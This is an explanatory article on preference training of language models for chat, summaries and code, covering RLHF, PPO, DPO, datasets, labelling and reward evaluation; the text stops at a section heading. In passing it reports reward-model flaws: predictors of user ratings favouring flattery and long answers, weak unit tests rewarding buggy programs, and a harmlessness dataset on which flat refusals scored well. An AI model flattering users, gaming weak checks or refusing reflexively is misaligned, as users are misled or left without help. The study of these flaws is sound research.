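# Preference training of language models for dialogue, summarisation and code

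## The three tasks and how preference training works

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. In pre-training, it learns to continue a huge body of existing text. Preference training then changes the model so that it produces outputs that people judge better, or that pass a check used in place of human judgement. Developers apply it to chat assistants, summarisers and models that write code. The procedure looks much the same for all three, but there is an important difference in who or what judges the outputs.

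A model trained only to predict text learns to reproduce both the good and the bad in its training data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should know common programming mistakes because users will want them fixed, but should write code like the rare good code in its training data rather than the average. Further training on good examples helps up to a point, but imitation treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Comparing two answers is also often easier than writing a good one, so comparisons provide information about quality with less effort.

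Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used such comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Two 2022 papers extended the method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* applied it to all kinds of written instructions, which produced the InstructGPT models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, applied it to open-ended chat.

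### Who decides what is better

Bai and colleagues print a test item, written by people, in which a user asks a chat assistant how the US presidential election works. One reply apologises, admits ignorance and suggests Google. The other explains the Electoral College fluently but says that there are 270 electors and that 250 are needed to win, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The honest, unhelpful reply is marked as better, but the scoring models that Bai and colleagues trained gave the false one a much higher score. No automatic check can settle a case like this, because someone has to decide whether a false answer is worse than no answer.

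Bai and colleagues usually had a crowdworker type a message, read two replies and pick the more helpful and honest one. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "honest" meant. In a separate set of conversations about harm, the workers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* reply, so training has to treat the picked reply as the worse of the two.

In a summarisation example from Stiennon and colleagues, a man of 20 writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival. They will cycle to the beach, where it will be too cool to swim, and he is nervous and wants tips. A model trained only on example summaries produced a summary that mentioned going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days ago and included a question about what to bring and do. The summary from a model with preference training included that it was his first date,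 that it was tomorrow, that they were cycling and that he felt nervous and excited. Hired labellers compared summaries like these only on how faithfully they conveyed the post to a reader who could not see it. The labellers could check every statement against the post, which a crowdworker asking about elections could not do. Their comparisons still involved taste, because a summary limited to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) cannot include everything, and someone must judge whether a detail such as the cycling is worth the space.

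Code can do without the human judge. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, asked a model for a Python function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Condensed, the model's answer was:

```python
def check(n):
    return n == 2 * int(str(n)[::-1]) - 1
```

The task came with three tests: the function must return False for 70 and for 23, and True for 73 (twice 37, minus one). A computer runs the function and checks its results against these. If one program passes and another fails, the first counts as better, without anyone having to read either. The tests can miss an incorrect program, though. A function that returns True for 73 and False for everything else would pass all three.

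The same task can have different types of judge. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) class summarisation and code as tasks with a "proxy" preference and only dialogue as a task with human preference, whereas Stiennon and colleagues paid people to compare summaries.

Six datasets recur in this literature:

- **TL;DR** (summarisation): about 3 million Reddit posts with their authors' own summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues filtered down to 123,169 posts and supplemented with 64,832 human comparisons.
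- **HH-RLHF** (dialogue): the chats of Bai and colleagues, with roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.
- **APPS** (code): 10,000 problems from programming websites, at introductory, interview and competition level, with 131,777 tests, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*.
- **CodeContests** (code): programming-competition problems, 13,328 for training, 117 for validation and 165 for testing, from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022).
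- **MBPP** (code): 974 short Python tasks for beginners with three tests each, from Austin and colleagues; the reversed-number task is one of them.
- **HumanEval** (code): 164 hand-written Python problems with 7.7 tests each on average, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*.

All of these date from 2022 or earlier and reflect the models available then. The best model Hendrycks and colleagues tried on APPS fully solved 1.12 percent of the test problems.

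### Tokens, policies and supervised fine-tuning

Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The computer draws one, appends it and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), this makes the model a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

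$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The formulas below use the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token.

Before preference training, developers usually carry out *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which they collect example answers and train the model to make them more probable. For TL;DR, the examples are the summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, which preference training will change. Another copy normally stays frozen as the *reference model*, a record of where the policy started. Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable SFT model for HH-RLHF, so they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred replies alone.

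### From preference pairs to a reward

A *preference pair* consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen ($y_c$) and the other rejected ($y_r$). Many papers write $y_w$ and $y_l$, for winner and loser. A pair gives an order and no magnitudes. To get a number that training can raise, researchers assume that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

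$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. The formula models disagreement between labellers as random.

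The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no preference probability. This leaves the zero point of the scale open (Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries average 0), and it also makes DPO possible.

A *reward model* is a network that estimates $r$. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the SFT model by adding one layer that outputs a single number, and then trained it on the pairs with this loss:

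$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training therefore pushes the score of the response the labellers chose up relative to the score of the one they rejected.

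With code, developers can skip training a reward model. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a reward model is unnecessary where the true reward is available, and a program that runs the tests can supply that reward directly, as an *execution reward*. A developer can also turn test results into preference pairs, with a passing program as chosen and a failing one as rejected.

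### Raising the reward without drifting too far

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains the policy to raise the learned reward, with a brake attached:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy generates. The second is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over those same responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as probable under the policy as under the reference model has a log-ratio of 2, which reduces its reward by 0.2 points.

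The penalty is used because a reward model is trained on only certain kinds of response, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses move further from them. Stiennon and colleagues also intended the penalty to keep the policy from producing only one type of high-scoring answer.

A computer cannot maximise this objective by ordinary differentiation, because drawing a token is a discrete step. The standard tool is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Applied to a language model, it runs as a loop:

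1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model, or the test runner, scores each response, and the KL cost comes off the score.
3. A further network, the *value function*, predicts from each point in the text what the final score will be. Comparing these predictions with the actual outcome gives every token an *advantage*, an estimate of how much better or worse than expected the choice of that token was.
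4. The optimiser makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, going over the batch several times. Then the loop restarts with fresh responses.

Repeated passes over one batch can wreck a policy, because the data describe a model that no longer quite exists. PPO limits the damage with a clipped objective. Write $\rho_t$ for the probability of a token under the policy now, divided by its probability when the response was sampled, and $A_t$ for its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

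$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho_t$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability has reached 1.2 times the old value. A token with a negative advantage earns nothing for falling below 0.8 times. The minimum makes the rule lopsided on purpose: it ignores a large change that would make the objective look better and counts one that makes it worse. Schulman and colleagues tested the rule on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit at all the average was −0.39.

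The clip limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty measures the policy's total distance from the reference model.

PPO is resource-intensive because it needs the policy, the reference model, the value function and usually a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues used the same model size for the policy, value function and reward model. The reward also comes only once per response, at the end, so it is unclear how much each token contributed to it.

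### Deriving DPO

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the same objective but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

Suppose the reward $r$ were known. For a given prompt, the best possible policy under the objective would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

That is, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale so that the total is 1. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over every possible response. To see that this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

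$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this expression into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ for any policy $\pi$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

As a practical recipe this is useless, because nobody can sum over every possible response to get $Z(x)$. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both. It cancels:

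$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The reward has disappeared, and what remains is a statement about policies. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, apply the same kind of loss as for the reward model, and the result is the DPO loss:

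$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In an example with one pair and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy starts equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, the modelled probability that the chosen response is preferred is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, so the policy makes the chosen response about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin inside the brackets is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. The modelled preference probability is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$.

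The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have shifted by a factor of $e^5$, almost 150, but the modelled preference is only 62 percent. When $\beta$ is small, the policy can change a lot while the modelled preference stays modest.

The update also weights each pair by the probability that the current policy implies for the wrong order. In the example, this weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38, so a pair that the policy already orders correctly has less influence. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

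Two properties of the DPO loss matter when comparing DPO with PPO. First, the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Values of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one would give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though the chosen response would have become *less* probable than it was at the start. Second, the pairs come from a fixed dataset, so the loss does not directly constrain responses outside it. PPO keeps scoring new responses from the current policy. *Iterative DPO* partly does the same by repeating the procedure in rounds, on newly sampled and labelled responses.

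### Win rate and pass@k

For dialogue and summaries, the usual measure is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's output to an alternative written by another model or a person. A win rate of 50 percent means the two sides are level. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare model summaries with summaries written by Reddit users. A preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) won 61 percent of the time, while a model ten times its size with only supervised training won 43 percent.

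Readers need to know the opponent and the judge to interpret a win rate. Rafailov and colleagues used human-written summaries as the opponent for TL;DR and the dataset's preferred replies for HH-RLHF. Their judge was GPT-4, an OpenAI model. A language model used this way is called an *LLM judge*. Bai and colleagues converted win rates into Elo scores, the rating scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 percent of comparisons.

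Code has an absolute measure, at least relative to a set of tests. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all of them. One could generate $k$ programs per problem and see whether any passes, but Chen and colleagues point out that the result can vary a lot from run to run. They generate a larger number $n$ instead, count the $c$ programs that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

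averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of $k$ programs that contain nothing but failures. Suppose that 3 of 10 programs pass. There are 252 ways to draw 5 programs out of 10, and 21 of them miss all three correct ones, so pass@5 is $1 - 21/252 = 0.92$. A tempting shortcut takes the 30 percent success rate and computes $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. It behaves as if the same failed program could turn up twice in one draw.

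They used $n = 200$. A single batch of that size gives pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 together, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as one reason to use the estimator.

Results depend heavily on $k$. Chen and colleagues' code model, Codex, solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with a hundred. Achieving the larger figure in practice requires picking a working program out of the hundred, which a programmer who has no tests yet cannot do. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* therefore also uses *n@k*, in which the system generates $k$ programs per problem but may submit only $n$ of them to the hidden tests. Xu and colleagues report their CodeContests results as 10@1k, meaning ten submissions from a thousand programs per problem.

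## Collecting comparisons for each task

Whoever or whatever compares the responses sets the standard that the policy will learn, including the parts of it that nobody intended.

### Dialogue

For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers compared replies during a live conversation, which continued from the reply they picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice, but Bai and colleagues used these ratings only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so the dataset contains no ties.

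Although the workers had a lot of freedom, the instructions were strict about invented facts. In one example from the instructions, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. A reply that quotes $317 counts as terrible because the assistant has no access to prices. In a great reply, the assistant admits this, recommends a search engine and estimates a few hundred dollars. Workers were also told to check facts, but Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much checking, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

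Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters. The first batch, of 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, used a model without preference training. For the second batch, of 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, the system generated several replies at a time, usually 16, and an early reward model selected the best. In the last phase, which lasted about five weeks, workers talked to models already trained with RLHF, with new versions roughly every week. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none for harmlessness. The later batches were meant to supply comparisons between good replies, which the first model rarely wrote. The harmlessness data gained little from this, since about 95 percent of its comparisons came from the first model.

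Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately because the two goals often conflict. For example, the most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is harmful, while an assistant that refuses every request is harmless but useless. Workers who judge only which reply is more helpful, or only which is more harmful, don't have to decide how to trade one goal against the other. Separate datasets also let developers set the balance later. Some early policies told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy, and Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

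Picking the *more harmful* reply let workers push the model as far into bad behaviour as it would go. In early trials, workers instead had to pick the less harmful reply while still trying to provoke harm, and some got confused and made errors. But because the chat continues from whichever reply the worker picks, choosing the more harmful one made conversations worse as they went on. Beyond the first turn, the data contain plenty of behaviour to avoid and hardly any good answers to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues had hoped for a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but a flat refusal was enough to score well on this data. They advise other developers to have workers choose the better reply.

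Bai and colleagues checked quality by reading samples of workers' conversations and did not filter workers by agreement. They assumed that people who wrote well and started interesting conversations would also judge replies well. When they later labelled about 320 pairs themselves, their choices matched the workers' about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They called this agreement poor, but suspected that these pairs were harder than the rest.

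Agreement is a doubtful way to assess workers in open-ended chat because each worker judges a different conversation. When Bai and colleagues had workers review one another's choices, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A low score could therefore mean either that a worker was careless or that they raised harder topics.

### Summaries

Stiennon and colleagues were trying to fix a problem in an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Labellers from an outside company had picked the best of four summaries, and they made the same choice as the researchers 46 percent of the time. Random guessing would have matched 25 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time. The labellers liked summaries that copied text from the post, and the project produced summaries that they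 rated highly but the researchers did not.

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few people to do the same and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger group. New labellers went through paid training, with immediate feedback on some of their choices, and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, 10 to 20 percent of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare labellers with one another. The researchers also ran a chat room and office hours, and they fired the weakest performers.

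A labeller first read each summary without seeing the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The labeller then read the post and rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, concision and style.

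In a separate exercise, labellers graded the output of finished models on seven-point scales for coverage, accuracy and coherence. Coverage is whether the summary includes the important information, accuracy is whether the post supports what the summary states, and coherence is whether the summary is easy to read on its own. A summary with even one small unsupported detail could score at most 5 for accuracy. The preference-trained models beat the supervised ones on every axis, most clearly on coverage. The largest of them got full marks for overall quality 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the Reddit users' own summaries. A plain comparison doesn't record this detail, so the training data look the same whether a labeller chose a summary because it was fuller or because it was more accurate.

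The summaries in the training pairs came from Reddit users and a changing set of models, which Stiennon and colleagues admit they chose without a systematic plan. In the largest batch (12,779 pairs), labellers compared a supervised model's summary with the Reddit user's own. In the next largest (11,346 pairs), they compared two summaries from that model.

Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of the comparisons that both groups labelled, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73 percent. Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72 percent of the time. Agreement with the researchers depended heavily on the difficulty of the pair, ranging from about 65 percent for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85 percent for the best labellers on the easiest. When researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. Some of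 the disagreement was therefore not a fixed difference in taste, although discussion can also lead people to adopt the most persuasive person's view.

A majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single label. Stiennon and colleagues still usually bought one label per pair, because this let them cover more pairs for the same money. Dropping uncertain labels or labellers with poor agreement generally made the reward model worse.

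Stiennon and colleagues selected and trained labellers to agree with them, while Bai and colleagues deliberately did not. The gap between 77 percent agreement for summaries and 63 percent for HH-RLHF therefore does not show that summaries are easier to judge than chat.

### Code: running the tests

Developers make pairs for code by having a model write several programs for each problem and using unit tests to sort them, as in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). In *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating LLMs* (2025), the model writes programs for the training tasks after supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers pair one correct program for each task with a randomly selected incorrect one.

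For code, tests replace both the instructions and the judge. Running the same program twice will normally give the same verdict, so there is no agreement rate to report. But a weak test makes the same mistake every time, so rerunning it won't reveal the problem. *CodeRL* (2022) compared how programs did on the example tests that come with a problem and on a fuller set of hidden tests. The large gap suggests that wrong programs were passing the example tests. If one of these programs is used as the chosen response in a pair, training rewards its bug.

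Sampling also fails to produce a pair when all the programs pass or all of them fail. Suppose that each program has a probability $p$ of passing, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ programs include at least one pass and one failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a model writes ten programs for a problem and each independently passes the tests with probability $p = 0.5$, there is a 99.8 percent chance that they include both a pass and a failure, and so yield a comparison. At $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$, the chance is under 10 percent. The dataset therefore consists mostly of problems of medium difficulty for that model. It loses most of the hardest problems, where the model has most to learn, and most of the easiest, where one passing program may still be far more readable or faster than another.

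On a hard problem with $p = 0.01$, sampling a hundred programs instead of ten raises the chance of a pair to 63 percent but takes ten times as much compute. A developer could also use a known solution as the chosen program, but it would probably differ from the model's failed attempts in style as well as correctness, and the policy might learn the style. Ranking failed programs by how many tests they pass would also produce some pairs, although a program that passes nine tests out of ten may be no closer to a correct solution than one that passes five.

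*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks each program into functions and tests them separately, so a sound function in a failing program can still get credit. Problems rarely come with tests for individual functions, so a language model writes them. The researchers run each test on a reference solution and keep it only if the solution passes. If a function has no valid test left, they use the result for the whole program and train with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. KTO doesn't need pairs, so even a problem on which every program fails can provide examples of what to avoid.

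A test that the reference solution passes might still be too weak to catch errors. The researchers therefore made small changes to the reference functions, such as flipping a comparison or replacing a return value, and ran the tests again. The tests caught 25,880 of the 27,958 altered versions (92.6 percent). This is encouraging, but it covers only the 11,705 functions that kept at least one valid test. A model that misunderstands a problem will also make different mistakes from the ones these changes introduce.

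### Code: mining GitHub commits

Relying on tests limits what kind of code can go into the dataset. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, object that test-based training needs self-contained programs, while most real code depends on other files and libraries. They instead get many of their pairs from the history of GitHub projects. A commit is a saved change to a project's files, so it comes with versions from before and after the change. If the change was meant to improve the code, the later version can serve as the chosen response and the earlier one as the rejected response.

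The hard part is finding commits with one clear purpose:

1. Paul and colleagues search openly licensed projects for commits that change a single file. They use search terms for five qualities: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security.
2. They train a classifier for each quality and keep the commits that it identifies with high confidence.
3. They look for projects with at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 reported issues, and keep changes that the maintainers merged and nobody later reversed.
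4. Several language models check each change, and commits with mixed or unclear purposes drop out.
5. A language model then writes an instruction to which the code could be a response, because a commit does not come with a user's prompt.

Paul and colleagues used this pipeline to build both a benchmark and a training set. The benchmark commits date from June 2019 to January 2021, while the training commits date from before March 2019 and come from different projects. The training set has more than 350,000 pairs, including some from programming contests and some made by inserting errors into responses. The pairs with inserted errors don't need a judge because the researchers know which version they broke.

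Commits provide labels for security and readability, which ordinary tests do not measure. These labels are indirect evidence, because a maintainer accepted the change but nobody compared the two versions as answers to the instruction, which was written later. The single-purpose filter is also imperfect. Paul and colleagues observe that improvements to speed or style often come with changes to what the code does, so a label for readability may partly reflect a bug fix.

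### Chat and code under one protocol

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people label responses to general and coding prompts in almost the same way, so the two tasks can be compared more closely. Two different models, from a set of 17, answered each prompt. Three to five annotators then rated the pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and justified their rating in a sentence or two. The dataset has 18,638 general and 8,857 coding samples, plus science and multilingual sections. Annotators for code needed work experience in software engineering and also had to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style.

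Wang and colleagues measure agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one annotator gives rating $i$ and another gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if their ratings were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Because the difference between ratings is squared, a disagreement twice as wide counts four times as much. Kappa is therefore not comparable with the percentages for HH-RLHF and TL;DR.

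Agreement between annotators was almost the same for general prompts (0.896) and code (0.897), but Wang and colleagues had already removed much of the disagreement. For each pair, they kept only the three ratings closest together, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. If five annotators gave −3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, for example, only the three 2s would remain, and the strong vote for the first response would be lost. After this filtering, both kinds of label were about equally consistent. It is unclear from these scores whether people found code easier to judge in the first place, both because of the filtering and because the two groups of annotators had different qualifications.

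The difference is clearer in the written justifications, where words about correctness appear in 55 percent of those for code and 49 percent of those for general prompts. Words about length or detail appear in 38 and 31 percent, respectively. These annotators did not judge code solely by whether it passed tests, and a reward model trained on their code labels alone did little better than chance at picking the correct program on one benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest combining their labels with data about correctness.

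### Labels from language models

A language model can also replace the human annotator. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but had a model choose the less harmful of two replies. The people trying to provoke harmful replies therefore did not also have to judge them, as the HH-RLHF crowdworkers did.

UltraFeedback and Nectar, two general-purpose datasets from 2023, used GPT-4 as the annotator. Wang and colleagues accept that this was better than using low-quality human labels, but they see several drawbacks. The labels can only be as good as GPT-4's judgement, which was right 86 percent of the time on a standard test of choosing between responses. GPT-4 also favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of the data. Wang and colleagues banned their own annotators from using language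 models.

In *Themis*, the models only decide whether a commit has a single clear purpose, while the programmer's edit determines which version is better. Requiring several models to agree protects against the quirks of any one of them, but not against errors that they share. Paul and colleagues make a similar criticism of other people's machine-written tests, which often depend on agreement between a model's tests and a model's programs. That agreement is not evidence that either is correct if both contain the same misunderstanding.

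### Signals from users

People who use a deployed model also show what they like, at no extra labelling cost. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply in a chat app. The researchers chose hearts over other signals, such as whether the user continues the conversation or comes back the next day, because hearts have a clear meaning, are common enough to use at scale and correlate with longer-term satisfaction. Most replies never get a heart, and its absence is hard to interpret because the user may have disliked the reply or simply not bothered to react.

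A heart also applies to one reply, so it does not produce a preference pair. The same is true when a programmer accepts or ignores a suggested completion in a code editor. Acceptance can reflect things that tests miss, such as whether the suggestion fits the surrounding code. But it only shows that the suggestion looked right at the time, and the programmer may later delete it or find a bug in it.

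*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, describes what can go wrong with thumbs-up ratings. The developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, these predictions ranked successive versions of the chat model much as a reward model trained on preferences did. As a direct target for reinforcement learning, they had several faults:

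- Users often gave no rating when the model asked a clarifying question and waited for the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Ratings clustered at the end of conversations, among the thanks and goodbyes, which favoured flattery.
- The share of positive ratings varied by activity, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could do well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply.
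- The predictor gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the latest reply.

After a failed experiment, the developers decided not to train directly on these predictions. They use them as additional scores when ranking several candidate replies.

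## Building and testing the reward signal

PPO and iterative DPO both need a way to judge new responses as the policy produces them.

### Four kinds of reward

Chat models are usually trained with a *scalar* reward model, the kind described earlier that outputs a single number. It needs only one pass through the network per response, and its scores are fine-grained enough that two responses rarely tie. But the scores come without explanations, so a developer who finds a high score on a bad reply has to guess the cause.

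A *generative* reward model writes its judgement in words. Often it is an ordinary language model prompted to grade one response, choose between two or rank several. Reasoning before the verdict can help when the model can work out the right answer itself, as in mathematics, but it takes longer. The grades are also coarse, so a correct program and a subtly broken one can easily both get 8 out of 10.

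A *rubric* is a written list of what a good response must do, which the judge reads along with the response. Rubrics work well for rules that someone can state in advance, such as which dangerous-sounding questions an assistant should answer, but help less when nobody can list in advance what will make a reply good. The wording also needs testing. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 100 practice cases from each of five domains to develop written guidance, then tests judges on the remaining cases.

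The fourth option, the execution reward, doesn't depend on a model's opinion at all.

For dialogue, a scalar model trained on comparisons is a sensible default, because much of what people like about a reply is hard to write down as a rule. But some requests contain rules that a few lines of code can check, such as avoiding the letter "u", and there is little reason to train a model for these. For summaries, a generative judge can check each statement against the source, but choosing what to leave out still requires a sense of what readers want. For code, tests are the obvious starting point if good ones exist and the program can run by itself. All four kinds of reward signal usually score the whole response, although developers can also reward individual steps.

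### Reading accuracy scores

Researchers usually test a reward model on response pairs held out of training, and measure the percentage of pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. These percentages are hard to compare across tasks because the labels differ in quality.

Suppose that a quarter of the labels are wrong. A perfect reward model would then score only 75 percent. Now take a reward model that is right about 90 percent of pairs, and whose errors are independent of the label errors. It agrees with the label when both are right ($0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$) and when both are wrong ($0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$), so it scores 70 percent. In general, a model with true accuracy $a$, tested on labels with error rate $e$, has a measured accuracy of

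$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With error-free labels, the same reward model would score 90 percent. A developer who saw 70 percent on chat and 90 percent on code might conclude that the model judged code much better, even though label errors caused the whole gap.

The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for TL;DR, where two labellers agreed on 72 percent of the training comparisons. If each pair has a right answer and labellers err independently with probability $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Setting this to 0.72 gives an error rate of about 17 percent, so a perfect reward model would agree with a labeller on about 83 percent of comparisons.

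The reward model's errors and the labellers' errors are probably not independent. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50 percent, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. A reward model will probably make errors on many of the same prompts. In the example above, the model that is right 90 percent of the time would score 85 percent if all its errors fell on mislabelled pairs, and 65 percent if none did. If labellers wrongly favour long replies, a reward model that learns this bias will even outscore one that judges every pair correctly, because it will match more of their labels.

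The number of options also matters. Guessing gets 50 percent when there are two responses and 25 percent when there are four.

### Scores on general requests

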